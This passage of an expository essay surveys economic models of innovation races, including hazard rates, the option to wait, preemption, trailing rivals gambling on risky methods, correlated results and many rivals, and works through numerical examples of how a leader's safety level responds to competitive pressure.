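A falling or uneven hazard rate also means that a date can satisfy the rule without being the best one. Suppose the rival will make a single attempt at the end of year 1, with a 30 percent chance of success, and will then give up. Releasing just before the attempt gives the leader 0.63. Waiting out the attempt and, if it fails, testing for as long as necessary gives the leader almost 0.70. If the attempt had a 40 percent chance of success, waiting would give less than 0.60, and the leader should release before it.

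### Treating the rival as a probability

The rule treats the rival as a danger with known odds that does not react to the leader. Kamien and Schwartz took this approach in *Timing of innovations under rivalry* (1972), which studied how fast a firm should develop a product when a rival might finish first. Their early work on rivalry assumed that the firm knew the cost of finishing by any given date and that finishing sooner cost more. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974) added uncertainty about how much work the project would need.

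The firm in the 1974 model cannot observe its rivals' research. It has one probability distribution for the date on which any of them might introduce a competing product, and it learns only whether one has been introduced yet. Kamien and Schwartz assume that the rivals' hazard rate never falls. This excludes a rival that may not be serious, because that rival's hazard rate falls with each month that passes without a competing product.

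Kamien and Schwartz find limited support for the idea that a threatened firm hurries. A possible rival lowers the expected reward, so a firm may decide not to start a project. Once the firm has started, its planned spending rises until it or a rival succeeds. Kamien and Schwartz also compare two otherwise identical firms, only one of which expects rivals. If the firms' spending paths cross, the threatened firm spends less than the other when it has done little work and more when it has done a lot. Kamien and Schwartz could not establish whether the paths cross.

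A rival's visible progress can also change a firm's view of its own project. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991), the firms don't know the true hazard rate of the research. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win, but it also learns that the problem may be easier than it feared. It may therefore expect its own discovery to take less time.

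### The option to wait

So far, waiting has helped because testing steadily improves the technology. It can also help because the leader keeps its choice open until it has learned more. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting.

In an invented example, a project costs 100 and would be worth 105 if a firm invested today, a gain of 5. By next year the project will be worth either 160 or 50, with equal probability. The average is still 105, but a firm that waits can decline to invest if the project is worth 50, so it gains 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. If the two possible values were 200 and 10, the average gain from waiting would be 50. Greater uncertainty about the prize makes waiting more valuable because the firm gains more from the good outcome and can still avoid the bad one.

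A rival makes waiting less valuable. If the rival takes the project during the year with probability $p$, waiting is worth $30(1-p)$, which still beats investing now unless $p$ is above 83 percent. Waiting loses much more value when the rival is also choosing when to invest. As Weeds (2000) explains in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, two identical firms that can each take the whole prize both want to invest just before the other. They keep moving their dates earlier to get ahead of each other until investing barely breaks even and the option to wait is worth nothing.

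This changes the case of the rival that is certain to arrive at year 3, because a known date reassures the leader only if the rival cannot bring it forward. If both can release at any time, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the same undercutting pushes safety towards zero.

In Weeds's model, a firm that starts research second may still finish first, because each firm pays to start a project and the discovery then arrives at a constant hazard rate. The value of the patent fluctuates in the meantime. Each firm knows everything relevant about the other, including whether it has started.

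The rival's hazard rate makes research less worthwhile for a firm that has not yet started, since the rival may win anyway, and this delays the firm's investment. But it also makes the option to wait less valuable, which speeds the investment up. When the fear of being beaten is strong, one firm starts early, the other follows, and both invest too soon for their own good. When it is weaker, both may wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each expects starting to set off a race. Weeds's numerical results suggest that joint delay becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile and when the hazard rate of discovery is lower.

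That volatility concerns the prize, which is the same for both firms. The standard predictions are that greater risk delays investment and makes waiting more valuable. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda argue in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events* that these predictions need not hold when the uncertainty is about the date of an unfavourable event. A leader worried about a dark horse usually faces this second kind of uncertainty, as the three-year examples illustrate.

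### When the rival's costs are hidden

The undercutting can slow when neither competitor has full information about the other. In *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999), two firms consider investing in a market that grows and shrinks, and the first to invest takes all of it. One of the paper's examples is Wal-Mart's early expansion into towns too small for a second discount store. Each firm knows its own cost of investing but has only a probability distribution for the other's. Both can see the state of the market and whether the other has invested.

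A firm with lower costs invests at a lower level of market income. So whenever income reaches a new high and the rival still has not invested, the firm can rule out some of the lower costs it thought the rival might have. The best point to invest is between the break-even point and the point at which a firm without rivals would invest, and the hazard rate determines where. This hazard rate is measured against rises in market income instead of time, but it has the same role as $h$ in the rule above.

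Lambrecht and Perraudin calculate how much uncertainty about a rival's cost matters, holding the rival's average cost fixed. A firm with no rival waits until income is 1.56 times the break-even level. The average firm waits until income is 1.30 times break-even when its rival's possible costs vary very widely, and 1.04 times when the rival is the most predictable they consider. As the rival becomes more predictable, the average value of a firm falls from 41 percent to 4 percent of its value without rivals.

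In this model, greater uncertainty about the rival gives a firm more time, the opposite of what happened in the earlier example, when luck spread the rival's possible arrival dates around year 3. Much of the difference comes from how the rival behaves. In the earlier example the rival does not respond, so the leader benefits from knowing its arrival date precisely. In this model each firm responds to the other, and precise knowledge lets each undercut the other's finishing date. The calculation also makes both firms harder to predict at the same time, so it does not show what happens when a predictable leader faces an unusually uncertain rival.

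### Reading a rival's silence

A leader that hears nothing about its rival may infer that the rival is absent or that it is quietly getting closer. The right inference depends on what the leader already knows.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms each improve an invention through research and decide when to patent it. Improvements arrive at random. Each firm keeps its own improvements secret and sees only that the other has not yet filed. Both know how many resources the other devotes to research and how often improvements tend to arrive, so neither doubts that the other is serious.

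A rival's silence is then worrying, because its hidden invention can only get better. The longer the race lasts, the more likely it is that one more improvement will prompt the rival to file. Each firm therefore patents only a very good invention at first, but lowers its standard as time passes. By contrast, in the case where the rival may not be serious, the leader responded to silence by testing for longer.

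Hopenhayn and Squintani show that secrecy still slows the race under some conditions on the payoffs. Firms would stop sooner on average if they could see each other's progress. If progress is visible, a firm that fears its rival will file first lowers its own standard for filing. The rival sees the danger and lowers its standard too, and both standards collapse at once. When progress is hidden, neither firm knows how close the other is, so the standards fall gradually.

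The leader may not even know whether it has a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models two competitors that each become able to move at a random, secret date. Each sees only whether the other has moved, and by then it is too late to move first. If rivals always moved as soon as they could, a competitor would do best to wait until the growth rate of its payoff equals the hazard rate, as in the rule above. But a rival that becomes able to move early also prefers to wait, and it benefits if its competitor believes it has no rival.

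Their solution can be applied to the safety curve used here, with each competitor becoming able to release at a constant rate of one third a year. In the resulting equilibrium, early arrivals release at various dates between 0.64 and 1.39 years, with safety ranging from 0.47 to 0.75. The leader's expected payoff is 0.47 at any of these dates, because the extra safety from waiting exactly offsets the chance that a hidden rival releases first. The rival's strategic waiting therefore doesn't reduce this leader's expected payoff, but it allows releases that are much less safe.

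If nobody has released by 1.39 years, each competitor can conclude that the other is not yet able to. Anyone able to release should still do so immediately, since a new rival may appear at any moment. The absence of a release shows that no rival was waiting, but it doesn't reduce the danger from a new one. In the earlier example it did reduce that danger, because it was evidence that no rival would ever come.

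*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) extends this work to ideas that need time to mature after a breakthrough. One example is a drug company deciding how many tests to run on a promising molecule. More tests make the drug safer and more effective, but a competitor may be developing a substitute in secret. The company knows when its own breakthrough came and how often breakthroughs tend to occur, but not whether its competitor has had one. If breakthroughs occur at a constant rate, every researcher develops an idea for the same length of time, stopping when the proportional gain from further work has fallen to that rate. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time while the returns to further work stay the same, later ideas get less development than earlier ones.

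One illustration is Charles Darwin's delay in publishing his theory of natural selection. In 1856 he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace and was torn between completing a full account and publishing a short one to secure priority. He decided to publish a sketch only when a second parcel from Wallace arrived in 1858. In the model, a researcher never gets such a warning and has to allow for an unseen rival from the start.

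When one researcher has breakthroughs more often than the other, the faster researcher lets each idea mature for longer because its opponent is less likely to disclose first. The slower researcher faces a greater risk of being beaten, so it discloses work at an earlier stage. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that widening this gap in breakthrough rates tends to lower the overall quality of research. A leader's advantage can thus let it test for longer while giving its trailing rival a reason to test less.

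## When the trailing rival chooses to gamble

So far, each rival's spread of possible outcomes has been fixed. But a trailing rival can often change its spread by switching from a conventional method to a long shot, and it may want a wider spread even if its average outcome gets worse.

Suppose the leader's performance is certain, and the rival's averages 1 unit lower, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rival wins only if it beats its average by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. A long-shot method would lower its average by another half unit but raise its standard deviation to 2. The rival would then be 1.5 units behind on average, but would need to beat that average by only three quarters of a standard deviation, so it would win about 23 percent of the time.

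With bell curves, a gamble that lowers the average by $g$ and raises the spread from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ helps a rival that trails by $L$ if

$$\frac{L+g}{\sigma_1} < \frac{L}{\sigma_0}$$

The rival in the example would accept an average loss of up to 3 units to get the larger spread. But if it were less than a sixth of a unit behind, it would reject even the half-unit loss, because it would already have a good chance of winning by the conventional method.

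A trailing rival does not always want the largest possible spread. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises competitors to choose maximum variability in a weak position and minimum variability in a strong one, but finds that an intermediate level is sometimes best. One reason might be that wilder gambles lose more on average. If the average loss grows with the square of the spread, and is half a unit at a spread of 2, the rival does best with a spread of about 2.8, which wins 24 percent of the time.

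When a rival chooses to gamble, the gamble always improves its chance of winning, but it can raise or lower the pressure on the leader to cut safety. In the next table, complete safety lowers the leader's performance by 6 units, and the rival's victory is worth nothing to the leader. A fully safe leader therefore begins to cut safety when the pressure exceeds 1.

| Lead | Rival's chance, conventional method | Rival's chance, gamble | Pressure, conventional method | Pressure, gamble |
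|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 38% | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2% | 23% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 11% | 0.0 | 0.6 |

At a lead of 0.1, the rival keeps to the conventional method. At 0.5, it gambles, which nearly doubles its chance of winning but more than halves the pressure on the leader. At a lead of 1, the gamble gives the leader a reason to cut safety that it would not otherwise have. The leader does best by cutting safety slightly, to about 0.97, but this raises its expected payoff only from 0.773 to 0.776. At a lead of 2, the leader should keep full safety whatever the rival does.

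If the rival picks its method after seeing the leader's speed, the leader also has to consider how its speed affects that choice. The rival switches to the gamble when the leader is ahead by a sixth of a unit. A little extra speed raises the leader's chance of winning four times as much just below that lead as just above it, because the gambling rival's results are four times as spread out. A leader that expects a gamble therefore gains less from extending a small lead.

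### Gambling during a longer race

In a longer race, competitors can change methods as their positions change. Whether a gamble is worthwhile at a given moment depends on how much a competitor gains by moving up compared with what it loses by moving down.

Suppose a competitor's chance of winning the race is 2 percent when it is two steps behind, 10 percent when one step behind, 50 percent when level, 90 percent when one step ahead and 98 percent when two steps ahead. If it is one step behind, a fair bet that moves it up or down one step raises its chance from 10 percent to an average of 26 percent, because it ends up either level, at 50 percent, or two steps behind, at 2 percent. If it is one step ahead, the same bet lowers its chance from 90 to 74 percent.

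In Cabral's 2003 model, the race has no fixed end, and each competitor repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving. Under the conditions he identifies, the leader's best response when its rival gambles is to choose the low-variance option.

A leader should still be ready to gamble if it loses the lead. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) analysed a contest with a fixed end date, in which two players control only how much a score fluctuates. One player wins if the score ends above zero, and the other if it ends below.

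Suppose that in such a contest one player is 1 unit behind, and gambling until the end would give the score a spread of 1. If the trailing player gambled until the end, it would win 16 percent of the time. If it could stop as soon as it edged ahead, and the leader never gambled, it would win 32 percent of the time, because it would no longer risk falling back. But if the original leader starts gambling as soon as it falls behind, the score keeps fluctuating, and the other player's chance of winning returns to 16 percent.

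Sometimes a leader should gamble while it is still ahead. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two players who influence how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not its average change. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is too far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

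Both players can want to gamble because they are not competing for a single fixed prize. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004, working-paper version), each player receives a continuous stream of payoffs that depends on how far ahead or behind it is. If the two payoffs always had the same total, a larger spread could help one player only by hurting the other. But suppose two firms earn 3 each when level, because they undercut each other's prices, while a clear leader earns 9 and a firm clearly behind earns 1. A fair bet on who pulls ahead then gives each firm 5 on average instead of 3. A leader with a narrow lead over such a rival should also gamble, and play safe only once its lead is large.

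A leader with a small lead can also gamble when it faces many rivals. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) models fund managers competing for rank over several periods. In the model, every manager starts with maximum risk. In the last period, the leader reduces its risk only if its lead is large enough, while the others stay at the maximum.

For instance, if ten rivals each trail by 1 unit and gamble independently with a spread of 2, a leader that takes no risk wins only 2.5 percent of the time. If it takes the same gamble, it wins about 19 percent of the time. With a lead of 5 units, it wins 94 percent of the time by playing safe and 80 percent by gambling.

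### A rival that can quit

The models described so far leave out two choices that a trailing competitor often has. It can accept a method with a worse average, as in the opening example, and it can abandon the race. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), named after a long, desperate throw in American football, includes both.

Two competitors see each other's progress and choose continuously between a safe method and a risky one. Over a short time $dt$, competitor $i$'s progress $k_i$ grows by

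$$dk_i = dt + a_i\,(\pi\,dt + \sigma\,dw_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is 0 for the safe method and 1 for the risky one. The safe method advances the project at a steady rate of 1. The risky method advances it at an average rate of $1+\pi$, where $\pi$ may be negative, and adds random fluctuations of size $\sigma$. The term $dw_i$ is the latest change in a continuous random walk that is independent of the other competitor's.

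The competitor ahead finishes at a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ and takes the whole prize, $B$. The one behind must take the lead before it can finish. Each pays a cost $c$ per unit of time while it stays in the race, and a competitor that quits cannot return.

In equilibrium, the trailing competitor quits when the gap reaches a boundary, $k^*$. Until then it always gambles, however poor the risky method is. If it played safe, the leader could too, and the gap would never close. The trailing competitor would be paying to stay in a race it could not win, so it would do better to quit.

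The leader's choice depends on the average return of the gamble.

- With a low return ($\pi \le 0$), the leader plays safe but switches to the gamble if the rival overtakes it.
- With a high return, both competitors gamble. The return is high if

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma} \ge \frac{\sqrt{\delta+\lambda}}{2}\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\lambda B}{c}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the competitors discount future payoffs, and $\psi$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the race becomes more profitable.

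- With a medium return, which is above zero but below that threshold, the leader plays safe while its lead is small and gambles when the rival is close to quitting.

In the medium case, a good result can drive the rival out and make the leader's victory certain. A bad result does little harm, because the leader is already far ahead.

A numerical example shows how far behind a rival can fall before it quits. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year, the prize is worth ten years of costs, $\sigma$ is 1 and neither competitor discounts the future. Solving Liu's equations for these values gives the following boundaries, measured in years of work using the safe method.

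| Average progress per year from gambling (safe method: 1) | Who gambles | Gap at which the rival quits (years) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | the trailing competitor | 0.71 |
| 0 | the trailing competitor | 1.15 |
| 1 | the trailing competitor | 1.64 |
| 1.2 | the trailing competitor, and the leader once it is 1.19 years ahead | 2.10 |
| 1.4 | both | 2.33 |

In the first row, the gamble sets the project back by an average of two years of work every year, yet a rival half a year behind still takes it. Without the gamble, the rival would quit as soon as it fell behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly found that a tiny head start can deter every rival when leapfrogging is impossible.

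The boundary may give the leader a reason to hurry that it lacked when the rival could not quit. Extra speed might push the gap past $k^*$ and make the rival quit for good, and the leader could then test without competition. This argument extends Liu's model, which doesn't include safety. Hurrying would work only if the rival could see the gap and would in fact give up.

Making success come sooner for whoever is ahead does not reliably drive the rival out. When the gamble has the same average as the safe method, the rival quits at a gap of 1.31 years if whoever is ahead needs five years on average to finish, 1.66 years if the average is about 17 months, and 1.50 years if it is six months. A shorter wait for the prize makes the race more profitable, which keeps the rival in, but also leaves the rival less time to catch up.

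### Playing safe with the method or with the product

In these models, a leader that "plays safe" chooses a method with a predictable result, which doesn't require testing its technology more carefully. Liu's safe method is safe only because its progress never fluctuates, and an engineer could follow it at full speed without running any tests.

Testing can make a leader's release date less predictable. Suppose a product will be ready in exactly 12 months without tests. With tests, it has a three in four chance of being ready in 15 months and a one in four chance of taking 27 months because the tests find a serious fault. The tests raise the average from 12 to 18 months and the standard deviation from 0 to about 5 months. A leader that cared only about a predictable release date would skip them. If performance instead meant how well the product worked, the same tests might reduce the variation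 by catching the worst faults.

A leader can also choose its method cautiously while pushing hard for speed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race with two stages of innovation. The trailing firm is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. The leader invests more than the trailing firm, and both compete harder in the later stage.

A desperate rival may cut its own safety as well as gamble on its method. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants chose the unsafe step more often when they were behind. If a failed gamble could harm everyone, the leader has to consider that harm as well as its chance of losing the race. Otherwise, the leader's best safety level still depends on how likely a near-tie is, and the equilibrium advice to choose a predictable method does not determine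 that level.

### When the rival has something to lose

The familiar explanation for such gambles is that a trailing competitor has nothing to lose, meaning that it loses nothing more by falling further behind. Cabral's 2003 model formalizes this intuition, which comes from sport. The explanation holds only if there is a limit to how much the competitor can lose by failing and the prize depends only on who wins.

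The limit on a trailing rival's losses can come from the rules of the contest or from the right to quit. Cabral and Anderson assume that payoffs are bounded, so beyond some point falling further behind barely matters. A player that cares mostly about immediate income might still refuse to gamble, because the benefits of catching up come later, which may be why their result is about patient players. In Liu's model, a competitor whose gamble goes badly can quit and stop paying.

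Without such a limit, the gamble in the opening example looks much less attractive. Suppose the rival goes bankrupt if it finishes more than 3 units behind the leader. This almost never happens with the conventional method, but it happens 23 percent of the time with the gamble. The gamble raises the rival's chance of winning by only 20 percentage points, so it is worth taking only if the harm of bankruptcy to the rival is less than nine tenths of the value of winning.

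The rival also has less reason to gamble if performance is rewarded even when it loses. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival and each unit of performance is worth $m$, win or lose. The gamble adds about 20 to the rival's average winnings from the prize, but it lowers average performance by 0.5, which loses $0.5m$. It is therefore worthwhile only if $m$ is below about 41. A company may be rewarded this way if it can sell an inferior product. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the winner takes all, but call this an idealisation because inferior inventions usually earn something.

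A fixed consolation prize has a different effect, because a narrow loser gets no more than one that finishes far behind. Liu extends the model to include a prize for the loser, and the three patterns of gambling remain. In the numerical example, if a loser that stays to the end gets a tenth as much as the winner, a rival whose gamble has an average return of 1 quits at a gap of 2.21 years instead of 1.64, so it keeps racing and gambling for longer. The rival would quit sooner if the money came out of the winner's prize and the total prize were small compared with the costs.

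To discourage a long shot, a leader would therefore do better to reward the rival's ordinary progress, for example by offering to buy its results at a price that rises with their quality. The leader could also make losing less bad for the rival by making its own technology safe. At an enmity of 0, a rival gains nothing by overtaking a fully safe leader, so it has no reason to gamble.

### Do competitors take too much research risk?

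A gamble that hurts the leader may still benefit everyone else. If two laboratories are looking for the same invention, society usually needs only the better result, and a wider range of possible results makes an outstanding one more likely. Economists in the 1980s asked whether competition leads firms to take more of this risk than is best for society.

Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. A second firm can choose the same range, or a range from 3 to 6 with the same average. If it chooses the wider range, each firm still has an even chance of winning. But the first firm can no longer be sure of winning with a result of 5, which is when winning is worth most. It wins more often with poor results, but those wins are worth less.

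If the winner earns an amount equal to its result, the second firm's expected earnings rise from 2.33 to 2.61 when it widens its range, while the first firm's fall from 2.33 to 2.28. The second firm gains 0.28, but society gains only 0.22 because part of the second firm's gain comes from the first firm. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the second firm will choose it even though society would be better off without it.

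Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much research risk if

$$1 + \frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)} > 0$$

where $f$ is the density of a firm's result $x$ and $f'$ is its slope. The condition requires that very good results are not too rare compared with slightly worse ones. A uniform distribution meets it, but a bell curve does not, because its upper tail falls too fast. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so firms with bell-curve results may still take too much risk. The proof also relies on the winner receiving the full social value of its invention and the loser receiving nothing.

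Two papers from the previous year obtained related results by studying the timing of discoveries. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, found that firms in a winner-takes-all patent race never take less risk than is best for society, and may take more, if invention times are distributed symmetrically around the average. This contradicted an earlier result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the difference between firms' choices and what is best for society depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how much the competitors dislike risk.

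Later models led to the opposite conclusion. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) models a simple product innovation contest in which firms take too little risk. *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure* (Kwon, 2010) models firms that divide their resources among several research projects and compete for a patent on each. These firms put too little into risky research, although they shift towards it as competition increases. Economic theory therefore gives no general reason to regard a competitor's long shot as wasteful.

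The case against a long shot is stronger when the firm taking it is behind. The two firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's example start level. Suppose instead that the second firm's range is 3.5 to 4.5, half a unit lower than the leader's, and that it can widen this to 2.5 to 5.5. Widening the range raises its expected earnings by 1.11 but lowers the leader's by 0.95, so society gains only 0.16. The trailing firm would pay up to seven times what the gamble is worth to society, because most of its gain comes from the leader.

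## Similar methods, different methods and many rivals

So far we have assumed that the leader's luck is independent of its rival's. But if two laboratories use the same method, a flaw in it sets both back and neither gains on the other. The spread in a rival's possible results threatens the leader only to the extent that those results vary independently of the leader's own.

Correlation measures how closely two results move together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls when the other rises. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two competitors' scores, the variance of the difference between them (the square of its spread) is

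$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_L\sigma_R$$

At zero correlation, the square root of this is the denominator in Skinner's rule for underdogs.

Suppose a leader and a very erratic rival both have a spread of 20 points. The leader is 10 points ahead on average, and complete safety again requires giving up 50 points.

| Correlation | Spread of the difference | Chance that the rival beats a fully safe leader | Pressure | Leader's best safety level |
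|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 36% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 31% | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 21% | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 13% | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the rival's spread is still twice the lead, but the rival is almost harmless because it does very well only when the leader does too. A perfectly predictable rival with the same average would be far more dangerous, because it would win whenever the leader fell more than 10 points below its own average, which happens 31 percent of the time.

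As the correlation rises to about 0.8, the rival becomes less likely to win, but near-ties become more common and the pressure on the leader to cut safety grows. A fully safe leader still has a reason to cut safety unless the correlation is above about 0.95.

Correlation doesn't protect a leader with a perfectly predictable score, because that score doesn't vary with the rival's. For a leader whose results do vary, opposite bets are the most dangerous, such as those two carmakers might make on the price of oil. At a correlation of −1, the difference between the scores in the example has a spread of 40 points, and the trailing rival wins 40 percent of the time.

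### Taking a different path

A trailing rival benefits from using a different method from the leader's, even if that method is worse. In the superconductor race that Cabral modelled in 2000, two laboratories with fixed budgets repeatedly choose between two research paths, and each success moves a laboratory up one step. Laboratories on the same path succeed or fail together, while those on different paths succeed or fail independently.

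The leader would lose more from being caught than it would gain from moving further ahead, so it wants to take the same path as its rival, while the trailing laboratory wants to take the other path. If the paths are equally promising, the race resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each laboratory then does best to choose its path at random.

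Now suppose one path is slightly better, working 50 percent of the time while the other works 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that the leader is one step ahead, and that its chance of winning the race is 50 percent when level, 80 percent when one step ahead and 90 percent when two steps ahead. In the equilibrium for a single round, the leader takes the better path 70 percent of the time and its rival takes it 30 percent of the time. The leader advances 0.47 steps on average and its rival 0.43, so the lead tends to grow.

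The trailing laboratory gives up some average progress on the 40 percent path for the chance to succeed when the leader fails. It doesn't gain a larger spread of results, since the 40 percent path is slightly more predictable than the 50 percent one. The leader's lead grows on average, but its chance of winning is about 78 percent, compared with 80 percent if both laboratories always took the same path.

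Cabral proves that the lead grows if the leader is already far enough ahead and the two paths are nearly equal. He also gives versions for smaller leads that depend on how patient the laboratories are. If one path is much better, both laboratories take it. In the example, that happens when the worse path works at most a quarter of the time. The result also requires the laboratories to choose at the same time. Cabral conjectures that a leader that could see its rival's choice first would tend to pull further ahead.

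### Covering the boat behind

Sailors call the leader's strategy in this game "covering". Dellenbaugh, the tactician on the yacht that successfully defended the America's Cup in 1992, says it usually means staying between the next mark and the boat behind. Covering is meant to reduce the risk from a change in the wind, since a shift helps or hurts both boats equally if they are on the same side of the course. He advises the boat behind to split away, because it won't pass the leader by following.

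*When the Leader Follows* (Ross and Sharapov, 2015) tested this with data from two-boat races in the America's Cup World Series. It distinguished copying the follower's moves from staying close to its position, and concluded that the two reinforce each other. The benefit depends on how uncertain the conditions are, how large the initial lead is and how the competitors' abilities compare. Working Capital Review reports that the analysis covered 79 races in 2011 and 2012, and that copying worked better in more volatile conditions but became unreliable when the boats were very close together.

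The yachts' instruments recorded their movements many times a second, so the researchers could observe copying directly. But the crews chose when to copy, and those that copied their rivals may also have been better at protecting a lead in other ways. This makes the races weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Dellenbaugh warns against close covering when the wind keeps swinging back and forth, but he is describing shifts that a skilled sailor can anticipate, so his advice need not conflict with the finding about volatile conditions. A leader who understands the shifts should use them, and one who is unsure should cover loosely. By the same reasoning, a research leader benefits most from copying when it cannot judge whether the rival's idea will work.

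Copying can be worthwhile even if the rival's method is worse. In the example with two spreads of 20 points, suppose switching to the rival's method raises the correlation from 0 to 0.9. The leader could then give up almost 7 points of its 10-point lead without becoming more likely to lose. If the switch doesn't reduce the lead, the leader's chance of losing falls from 36 to 13 percent, although the table above shows that its best safety level also falls, from 0.99 to 0.96.

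A laboratory can rarely copy a rival as quickly as a yacht's skipper can. A skipper sees the boat behind turn and can turn within seconds, while a research leader may not discover its rival's method for years and then needs time to master it. Imperial College London, where Ross and Sharapov did the work, adds that copying fails if the leader is much slower at carrying out the same moves. Copying may also be the wrong strategy for a competitor that cares about absolute performance, because if both sides fail, the leader stays ahead but still has a poor result.

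A leader with enough money can keep its own method and pay a second team to try the rival's. Suppose the rival's idea has a 20 percent chance of working, and the rival overtakes the leader only if it works. If the second team would also succeed whenever the idea works, the leader removes nearly all of the danger of being overtaken without giving up its main programme. It also doesn't have to reduce its safety work, provided the money for the second team does not come out of its safety budget.

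### One long shot or twenty

A leader may face many dark horses, none of them very likely to succeed. If each of $n$ independent rivals has a probability $p$ of overtaking it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The next table compares rivals whose results are independent with rivals whose results are correlated. Each rival has a 5 percent chance of success in every column. In the middle column, all the rivals depend on the same idea, which has a 10 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of making it work.

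| Number of rivals | Independent long shots | One shared idea, separate attempts | Identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |

If each idea has a 5 percent chance of working, twenty rivals that share one idea are less dangerous to the leader than three with separate ideas, which together have a 14 percent chance of overtaking it. The twenty are also easier to guard against, because the leader can protect itself from all of them by backing the shared idea too. If it faces ten rivals with independent ideas, backing one of those ideas only reduces its chance of being overtaken from 40 to 37 percent.

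Sharapov and Ross (2023), in *Whom should a leader imitate?*, used a computational model and an empirical test to compare two simple rules for choosing a single rival to copy. Copying the rival with the most similar attributes works better when changes in the environment are rare and minor, while copying the rival closest in rank works better when they are frequent and large. A dark horse may be neither of these rivals, since it can rank low and use an unusual method.

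Many rivals can justify a safety cut that one would not. If the leader's score is certain and the rivals are independent, the leader's chance of beating them all is the product of its chances of beating each one, so the pressures to cut safety from each rival add up. In an earlier example, a rival with a 5 percent chance of leaping ahead, by anything from 0 to 1 unit, exerted a pressure of only 0.053. A fully safe leader has no reason to cut safety until it faces 20 such rivals, and then its best safety level is 0.95. With 40, the best level falls to 0.49. If all the leaps came from one idea and covered the same distance, 40 rivals would exert no more pressure than one.

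### When a large spread beats a good average

A wide spread of results becomes more valuable relative to a high average as the number of competitors grows. March (1991), in *Exploration & Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, compares one organisation with $N$ identical competitors, all with independent bell-curve results. Against a single competitor, a higher average gives the organisation a better than even chance of winning, whatever its spread. As $N$ grows without limit, the average becomes irrelevant.

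For example, a dark horse might have an average of −0.5 and a spread of 2, while each of its competitors has an average of 0 and a spread of 1.

| Number of competitors | Dark horse's chance of finishing first | Equal share of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 9% |
| 100 | 7% | 1% |

The dark horse is the underdog against one competitor, but against a hundred it is about seven times as likely to win as it would be if everyone had the same chance. Finishing first in a large field takes an exceptional result, and the dark horse produces those more often.

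March concludes that if weaker competitors can choose riskier methods, stronger ones have to do the same. Both then compete for extreme results, and ability and effort matter little. He also notes that knowledge often makes performance more reliable. An organisation that learns to avoid bad results may raise its average but become less likely to finish first if it also loses some of its best results.

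March's calculation assumes that competitors' results are independent. Luck that affects every competitor equally, such as a change in the price of equipment, makes each one's result more uncertain without changing their ranking. In a crowded field, the dark horse is helped only by the uncertainty it doesn't share with its rivals.

### The shape of luck

More rivals make each competitor less likely to win, but that alone doesn't determine how hard it will try. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies equally able competitors whose results are effort plus independent luck. Extra effort changes who wins only if a competitor's luck nearly matches the best luck among its rivals. With more rivals, that best luck tends to be more extreme, so the effect on effort depends on how common such extreme luck is.

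If all amounts of luck within a range are equally likely, the number of rivals does not affect each competitor's effort. If greater luck is always rarer, each competitor tries less hard as the field grows, and if greater luck is more common, each tries harder. If luck follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as the bell curve, each competitor's effort is the same with two or three competitors and falls as more join.

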